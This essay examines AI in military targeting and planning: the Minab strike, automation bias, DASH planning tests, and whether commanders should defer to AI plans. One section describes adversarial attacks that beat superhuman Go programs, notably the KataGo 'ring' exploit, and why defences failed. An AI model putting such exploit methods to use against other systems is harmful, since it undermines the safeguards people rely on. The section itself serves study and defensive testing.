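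### Which mistakes more time would have caught

Slowing down would have helped with only some of these failures. The answers in the table are inferences from the published account.

| Failure | Would more time have caught it? |
|---|---|
| The database still listed the site as military | Not by itself, since the error had already survived for years and through several reviews |
| The 2019 remark was in an unconnected tool | Only if a reviewer knew about the tool and searched it |
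| Staff used old imagery | Probably, if they had ordered a new picture and compared the two |
| Nobody found the public evidence of a school | Probably, because a web search takes minutes |
| Some staff thought MSS would flag stale data | No, because they thought the check was already happening |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Only with more people, and if commanders had asked them |

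The last row is partly a matter of workload. If a specialist spends half an hour on each of 1,000 first-day targets, the work takes 500 hours, which is a little over a week for ten people and more than 12 weeks for one. A lone specialist could still have picked out the riskiest targets, such as those near homes, but an old entry for a naval compound might not have looked risky.

More reviewers would not have been enough either if they all worked from the same record. Suppose three people review each target and each has a 70 per cent chance of catching a mistake. If they use separate evidence, all three will miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they all rely on the same old picture and the same database entry, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and the second and third reviewers will add very little. Albergotti notes that people with outdated information had little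 reason to doubt that the site was military.

Extra time is useful when it is spent on evidence from outside the target folder. For Minab, that would have meant checking one recent picture or searching the web once. A commander who doesn't have time to check every target this way could require it for those that haven't moved in years. Their records have had the most time to go out of date, and the targets are the least likely to escape during the check.

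### The checks Palantir added

After the strike, Palantir gave MSS new functions that recheck the intelligence for each target, looking for anything that would rule it out and flagging inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts also want to compare every target automatically with public services such as Google Maps and have a reviewer check any mismatches.

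This is a promising use of software, because a false alarm only takes up some of a reviewer's time. If 10 entries on a list of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags 8 of them along with 5 per cent of the 990 correct entries, reviewers would have about 58 flags to check. At half an hour each, that would take 29 hours, so 20 reviewers could examine every flagged entry properly in about an hour and a half and still keep to a demanding timetable.

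The other 942 targets are not flagged, but two of them are wrong. If reviewers assume that an unflagged target is correct, they will check these less carefully or not at all. Whether they then miss more errors overall depends on how many they caught before. Reviewers who used to catch 5 of the 10 errors unaided will catch more with software that finds 8, even if they stop checking unflagged targets, but fewer if it finds only 3.

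Nobody outside the programme knows which case applies to MSS, because no figures for missed errors or false alarms have been published. Testers could find out fairly simply by inserting known mistakes into a practice list and counting how many the software and the staff catch, separately and together. But testers may be in short supply. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, found that Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's office for operational testing, according to Tom's Hardware.

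### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists have studied this problem for decades. They call it automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. They distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which people follow the machine's wrong advice. The staff who expected MSS to warn them about old intelligence seem to have made an error of omission.

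In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, even though the gauges contradicted it.

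*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a larger study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, examined who is most susceptible to automation bias. It tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, and could change their answers after receiving advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most.

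If military staff behave the same way, a short training course could turn them from healthily suspicious users into the most trusting ones. The number of people using MSS roughly doubled in the first nine months of 2026, so a large share are probably still fairly new to it. But the study's participants were members of the public with no training in identifying aircraft and nothing at stake. The study is better evidence about how knowledge of AI affects trust than about how often a targeting officer would defer to the machine.

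Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested simulated decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, more than 550 people saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its mark, and they had to say which it was and whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then gave them random advice. When the advice contradicted their answer, they changed their minds in more than half of the cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

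The task was deliberately hard, and people who are unsure what they saw have good reason to listen to a second opinion. An analyst with a clear satellite picture and ten minutes would have firmer grounds for disagreeing, but the analyst with 72 seconds is closer to the situation in the experiment.

Newer work suggests that language models' mistakes can mislead even professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. Half received sound advice from a chatbot on every case, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73 per cent. The sample is small, but the doctors were working in their own field and were free to ignore the chatbot.

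None of the four studies recruited people who prepare strikes, and in each one an experimenter decided how often the machine would be wrong. Deferring to a machine is sensible if it is right more often than its user. A fair test of targeting staff would therefore put them under wartime time pressure and compare how often they correct the software's errors with how often they overrule it when it is right.

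Long use of the software may also change the people who review its output. Arthur, Ayers and colleagues, most of them from the NGA, raise this concern in *Human-On-The-Loop*. They quote the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who warned in 1983 that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy ones. An analyst who has labelled thousands of ordinary barracks may notice when one has a playground. If software labels all the ordinary barracks, new analysts will see only the doubtful cases and have less experience of what normal looks like.

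### Intelligence without human hands

Analysts had looked at the Minab site at some point, but the NGA now also distributes intelligence that no analyst has seen. Freedberg (2025) reported in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* that the agency puts a standard border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around these products. Whitworth, then the agency's director, said that "no human hands" took part in producing them and that they went to readers as senior as the president.

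The plan to send commanders fully machine-generated intelligence by June 2026 is harder to trace. Tom's Hardware reports it alongside Whitworth's "no human hands" remark, as though both described something still to come. But Whitworth made the remark in June 2025 about products already in circulation, so machine-generated products appeared at least a year before the date in the plan. Hvylya reports that the agency had accredited two AI models for targeting by the time he retired in November 2025. It remains unconfirmed whether the agency went further in June 2026, for example by having language models write whole reports for commanders.

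The label is a sensible precaution. It shows whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the result or did both. Whitworth wanted readers to use it to ask further questions. He also said that for work such as targeting, a model may need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check".

It is less clear what happens to the label when the product becomes one of many inputs to MSS. Suppose a model reads a satellite picture and reports a missile store, and a second model uses that report to rank the building as a first-day target. The officer who approves the strike may then be the first person to consider whether the building is a missile store. The officer can ask an analyst to look at the picture if the label comes through with the nomination. Without it, a machine's guess may look the same on the screen as a finding that took an analyst a week.

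## Would surprising strategies found in games work in war?

An analyst can check a machine's claim that a building holds missiles by ordering a new picture of it. A plan that looks wrong but might be brilliant is harder to test, because whether it works depends on what the enemy does next. AlphaGo could evaluate a move by simulating many ways the game might continue, but a military planner has no equally reliable way to simulate a war.

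### What AlphaGo had and a commander lacks

AlphaGo benefited from five conditions that war does not fully offer.

| | Go | War |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Both players see every stone | Each side hides its forces and sets out decoys |
| Rules | Fixed before the game starts | Either side can bring in new weapons or allies, or widen the war |
| Simulator | A computer reproduces the game exactly | A model leaves out things that may decide the outcome |
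| Practice | One of AlphaGo's networks played itself 30 million times | Each war happens once |
| Score | The side that surrounds more territory wins | Governments disagree about what counts as winning |

Programs can cope without some of these. Libratus won at poker without seeing its opponents' cards, but it had a full list of the cards in the deck and could calculate how likely each hidden hand was. In war, nobody has a complete list of the plans an enemy might have. Even in poker, Scharre reports, human players sometimes found situations that Libratus had not worked out properly. Its developers ran extra calculations at night, while the players slept.

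Changes to the rules caused more trouble. Whenever the makers of Dota 2 added characters or items, OpenAI's researchers had to modify their program, a process they called "surgery". In one match the audience chose a weak team for the program, and it kept using its familiar tactics, which didn't suit the characters it had been given. The researchers knew what had changed, but an enemy who has altered his tactics will try to hide it.

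The simulator is probably the hardest thing to replace, because practice games depend on it. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the US Department of the Air Force, as saying on 30 November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate" into wargames. He hoped AI "personas" of commanders and operators might help. The Air Force plans to use AI on both sides of its wargames, and in 2025 it asked companies for games in which a software agent represents every entity.

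Such games could supply millions of practice wars, but a program trained in them learns to beat a simulated Chinese commander, who may not act like a real one. China has fought no major regional war recently that Americans could observe. A retired general at the same event thought this made simulating Chinese decisions especially useful, but it also leaves little evidence to check the simulation against.

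Davis wrote in 2019 that machine learning could not predict elections, sports contests or international conflicts reliably enough for decisions about war and peace. AI has improved greatly since then, but the number of past wars it can learn from has hardly changed. *The problem with the Army's 'Go' metaphor*, a C4ISRNET commentary from the same year, criticized officials for treating Go as a key to Chinese strategy. It argued that decades of progress at the game, by people and programs, had not produced strategic insight.

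### One missing road

A good search can produce a useless plan. For example, suppose an enemy port supplies three garrisons. Each day, 8 truckloads reach the first by a road over a bridge, 5 reach the second by a mountain road, and 3 reach the third by a coastal road. An older, unused road to the first garrison could carry another 8 a day. The map shows no second route to the other two.

Software that tries each cut in turn and counts what still arrives will recommend cutting the mountain road, which stops 5 loads, more than any other single cut. Planners who look at traffic will want to cut the bridge because it is the busiest link, but the trucks can then switch to the older road. The software's choice is, in a modest way, a Move 37, because the planners had overlooked the mountain road.

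Suppose the map omits a farm track that runs from the first garrison to the second and can carry 5 loads. If the mountain road is unusable, the second garrison's trucks can take the older road to the first garrison and then the track.

| Link cut | Loads arriving, according to the model | Loads arriving in fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Bridge road | 16 | 16 |
| Mountain road | 11 | 16 |
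| Coastal road | 13 | 13 |

The search correctly found the best move in the model, but that move achieves nothing in the real world. The best target was the coastal road, which carries the least.

A staff that doubted its map could allow for the chance that it was wrong. If p is the probability that the mountain road has no alternative, cutting it stops 5p loads on average. If patrols have confirmed that the coastal road has no alternative, cutting it stops 3 loads. The mountain road is then the better target only if p is above 0.6.

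Supporters of AI can reply that software could repeat the search on thousands of versions of the map, with roads added or removed, and choose a plan that works on most of them. This would help if the enemy used a road that somebody had suspected might exist, but not if the enemy moved the supplies by fishing boat and nobody had thought to put boats in the model.

Searching more plans can also make the chosen one look better than it is. Suppose every plan has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the model's estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the software searches 100 plans, the highest estimate will average about 75 per cent. If it searches 1,000, the highest estimate will average about 82 per cent, but the chosen plan will still fail half the time.

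Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and it especially affects surprising plans. Armies have tried the familiar plans, so estimates of how well those work are likely to be more accurate. Estimates for untried plans vary more widely, so some of those plans reach the top of the list because they are overrated. AlphaGo's developers could correct such errors because the program could play millions of games, and moves it overrated would lose games.

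### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

Air combat can test whether skill learned in a simulator carries over to real machines. In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest between AI programs flying simulated F-16s. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the program from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, beat programs from seven other companies and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. Scharre gives the score as 15–0, perhaps because he counts the fights differently. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports that the runner-up also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

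The contest was much easier for the AI than combat would be. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* explains that both aircraft were unclassified, open-source models and that Heron's program had perfect information about both. That information helped it make the precise, head-on gunshots that human pilots found so hard to match. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated for DARPA, told C4ISRNET that the AI worked "in this limited area, in this specific scenario". Officials said during the broadcast that AI still had a long way to go before pilots would hand over control in combat, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

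The programme then moved to real aircraft, and in December 2022 AI software first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023 it flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The agency announced in 2024 that the safety pilots on board had not needed to take over during the dogfights, but it did not say which side won. It also said engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

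Some of the skill therefore survived the move to real aircraft after much more engineering, but it is unclear whether the surprising head-on tactic did. Dogfighting is also a favourable case, because engineers know how an F-16 flies, an engagement lasts minutes, and a crew can repeat it the same afternoon. A military that bombs an enemy's repair workshop cannot rerun the following month of the war with the workshop intact to see what difference the bombing made.

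### How people beat superhuman Go programs

AlphaGo lost one game to Lee Sedol, the fourth. At move 78, counting both players' moves, Lee wedged a white stone between black ones in the centre of the board. AlphaGo's policy network had estimated the chance of that move being played at about 1 in 10,000, roughly the same as for Move 37, so little of the search had gone into replies to it. AlphaGo replied badly at move 79, when its value network still estimated its chance of winning at around 70 per cent. That estimate collapsed only at about move 87. Players who studied the game later concluded that a correct reply would have defeated Lee's idea.

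For several moves the program was confident in a position it was losing. A planning system that spends little time on unlikely enemy responses has the same weakness, and an enemy has good reason to look for such responses. A commander who relied on the software's confidence would learn of the danger late.

Research on KataGo, an open-source program that plays better than any human, suggests that more training did not solve the problem, even though DeepMind's later versions were far stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. This opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it.

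Its best-known trick is to let KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group, and then surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human experts learned the method and, without a computer's help, used it to beat leading programs.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on handmade examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

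An enemy would usually have a harder task than these researchers, who could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of the program. A military can also attack its own software before an enemy does, and the Go results are a good argument for doing so. But they also show that a defence can pass every known test and still fail against someone who searches for new attacks. An excellent record against ordinary opponents is very weak evidence of how a program will perform against an opponent who has studied it.

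### Machine-made plans in Air Force experiments

The US Air Force has tested planning software in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the first, in 2025, officials claimed that AI made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes. In the second, crews and software chose aircraft and weapons for a set of targets. The crews produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software was therefore about 400 times as fast per plan.

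Some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, who helped to lead the project, gave the example of a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor against a target under cloud. That error is harder to spot than assigning a tank to an air mission. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the crews took to write three plans themselves.

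The Air Force's own account is more favourable. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that after two weeks of development, the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 for each problem. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised that to over 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, about 90 of every 300 options would be unworkable.

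The third experiment, in September 2025, set harder problems that combined air operations with space, cyber and naval ones. The human crews took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and evaluators judged 48 per cent of them viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 per cent of the plans from the best AI tool.

The director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave several caveats about this result in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training and put them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, which the software retained but people tended to forget. The company behind the best tool had also reworked the spreadsheets and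 text so its program could use them. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operations, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

Weather, which had spoiled some of the earlier plans, was also missing from most of the simulation. Henley explains in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that staff announced closed airfields and delays by hand. One lieutenant called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. This seems a fair description of a useful staff tool, but such plans are well short of brilliant, unpredictable strategies.

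In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool. One proposed options for dealing with a target, another ranked the aircraft or other means of carrying them out, and a third built the supporting plan. A battle manager said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now finish five or six in that time. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was continuing (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that the operators also looked for flaws in the tools' logic, and developers sitting behind them made changes on the spot.

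These experiments are good evidence that software can assemble workable plans quickly. They are much weaker evidence that it can find surprising ones, because "viable and tactically valid" describes a plan that makes sense to people who know the accepted tactics. The experts in Seoul would probably have judged Move 37 invalid. A plan can also meet that standard and lose to an enemy who anticipated it.

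### What nomination systems do instead

No public account shows that MSS or any other fielded system for nominating targets searches as AlphaGo did, by playing out each option against a model of the enemy and learning from millions of results. Lavender's scores, as officers described them, are closer to the output of AlphaGo's policy network than to the results of its search. If Gospel met its stated goal of always matching a human researcher's choice, it could never surprise that researcher as AlphaGo's Move 37 surprised Go experts.

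There may be exceptions, since the Air Force did not identify the companies behind its experimental tools, and their methods may include some form of search. Language models can also propose ideas that no officer has had. But a model can suggest bombing an obscure workshop, and write a convincing paragraph about what the enemy would do afterwards, without calculating the enemy's response.

### What could check a war plan

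AI has produced new ideas in mathematics as well as in games, and in mathematics even a surprising idea can be easy to check. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The company said that results without such proofs could contain errors. A mathematician who finds a proof bizarre can still accept it once the computer has checked it.

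Nobody can verify a war plan this way, but staff can check parts of one. The example in the table is the plan to cut the mountain road.

| Claim in the plan | What could check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft can reach the road with a suitable weapon | Software, using ranges, fuel and weather | Whether the data is current |
| The road has no alternative | New pictures, patrols and records of where trucks go | Routes that nobody thought to look for |
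| The road is a lawful target | Analysts and a military lawyer | Who will be on it when the weapon lands |
| The enemy cannot adapt in time | Officers or a rival program playing the enemy | What the real enemy will do |
| Fewer supplies will help to end the war | Historical comparison and argument | Almost everything |

Software is most useful for the first row, and the DASH experiments mainly tested claims of that kind. Adversarial testing should be used for the fourth row. A team with full access to the planning software could reward a second program for finding enemy responses that make the software's recommendations fail. If the second program soon found the farm track or the fishing boats, the commander would learn of a weakness in the recommendation without striking anything.

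A commander can also ask for a prediction that will quickly prove false if the plan is wrong. For instance, the staff might predict that deliveries to the second garrison will stop within two days of the strike. If trucks are still arriving on the third day, the model has missed a route, and the commander can cancel any later strikes that depend on the model. This limits the damage from a bad model, but it doesn't prevent deaths in the first strike.

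### The commander's dilemma

Simpson describes the problem as a choice between trusting the machine and trusting oneself. A commander who receives a strange recommendation cannot tell beforehand, from its strangeness alone, whether it is brilliant or mistaken. If she rejects it, she can defend her decision by her profession's accepted standards, but she may give up a decisive advantage. If she follows it, she may waste forces she needs elsewhere or send soldiers to their deaths for a reason she cannot see.

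The obvious answer is to test the system in training, and Simpson agrees that an army would be unprofessional not to. But he points out that the software's value depends on how well it predicts a particular enemy, who doesn't take part in the exercises. Once the fighting starts, the enemy adapts, so the commander has to keep deciding whether the system's past performance still applies.

Software with a good overall record can also give bad advice when it surprises the commander. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations in exercises. Of these, 950 look sensible to the commander, and 940 of them prove sound. The other 50 look wrong, and only 10 prove sound. The software has been right 95 per cent of the time overall, but only 20 per cent of the time when its advice looked wrong to her, and she needs the second figure to decide whether to follow a surprising recommendation.

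A commander can judge a surprising recommendation by more than the system's general reliability, though Simpson writes that she has nothing else to go on. Her staff could keep a separate record for surprising advice, though it would grow slowly and would depend on exercises that had judged the outcomes correctly. She can also examine the reasons for the advice. In Simpson's example of a tank sent into a town, the advice depends on there being almost no enemy infantry nearby. If the software displays that estimate, she can send a drone to look. Deciding whether to follow the advice is hardest when the software doesn't show its assumptions or there is no time to check them.

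Even good advice from an AI tool provides no advantage if users switch the tool off, and they sometimes do so before it has a track record. The War Zone describes earlier DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

### Where responsibility goes

Simpson argues that unpredictable brilliance weakens the moral difference between having a human in the loop and leaving them out. He imagines a ship's defence that must hit 1,000 incoming drones within five seconds, while an operator holds down a button to approve the shots. She is formally in the loop, but she can't make an informed decision about any of the shots. Blaming her for a mistake would be exploitative and would conveniently protect the institution that put her there.

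He thinks a commander who receives a surprising recommendation is in a similar position, even if she has hours to decide. She did not test the software or approve it for use, and she cannot judge its advice by ordinary military principles. If she follows the guidance she was given for using it, responsibility for a bad result falls mainly on the people and bodies that approved and regulate the system. In some cases, he adds, nobody may deserve blame. By the same reasoning, she deserves no credit for a victory, which he expects will upset armies that have honoured great commanders for centuries.

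He is right that those who approve such a system should answer for it. It would be unfair to let them field software whose advice users cannot assess and then blame the users. But responsibility does not shift to them as completely as he suggests, at least for choosing targets. The officers who attack a target still have a legal duty to verify it. Certifying the software cannot establish that this workshop repairs missile tankers today, so an officer who did not try to find out would still have breached that duty.

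The institution may also avoid being held responsible, as has happened so far after the strike on the school in Minab. Simpson's arrangement would work only if particular officials had to sign for a system's known limits and investigators published what went wrong.

### Is there a duty to comply?

Simpson's boldest conclusion is that a commander has a duty to follow an AI's plan, even if nobody can explain it, when the plan would achieve the aim better and this is "known within their military". The argument rests on a comparison with medicine. A patient may refuse an AI's recommended treatment because nobody can explain the recommendation, even if refusing makes recovery less likely, since the patient bears the risk. Soldiers accepted danger when they joined, but they do not vote on each operation. In return, Simpson argues, their commander must expose them only to the risk that the campaign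 requires, and must also minimise the risk to civilians. She is therefore not free to accept worse results for the sake of an explanation.

The argument is persuasive for narrow, repeated tasks. Suppose software has chosen routes for 10,000 supply convoys, and fewer soldiers have died on them than on comparable convoys that officers planned. If a commander ignored the software's route out of pride and lost a convoy, that decision would be hard to defend.

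But this condition is very hard to meet for a surprising plan. Simpson himself says in a note that nobody can know, before or after the event, whether the machine's plan was less risky than a human one, because only one of them happens. It would also be hard for an army to learn whether the machine's advice is better on average. Doctors learn this about a drug by giving it to some of many similar patients and comparing them with the rest. Armies cannot do the same with wars, and only a few cases in any record would involve surprising advice.

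Civilians make the condition even harder to meet. The families living near the workshop never agreed to any risk, so to show that the software was better by Simpson's own standard, a record would have to include civilian deaths as well as missions won and soldiers saved. Armed forces often count civilian deaths badly or dispute them.

An explanation can expose a flaw in the plan as well as reassure the person who asks for it. If the software shows that its plan depends on the second garrison having no other road, an analyst knows to look for one and may find the farm track. A commander who insists on seeing the assumptions may therefore be more likely to achieve the aim, which Simpson puts first.

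A general duty to follow the software's recommendations would also remove a defence against an enemy who had learned to exploit it. When the ring attack works against KataGo, a reasonably good human player can see that the program's stones are in danger, even though it would easily beat that player in a normal game. Similarly, an officer who is much worse than the software on average may still catch a mistake induced by an enemy, provided she is allowed to overrule the software.
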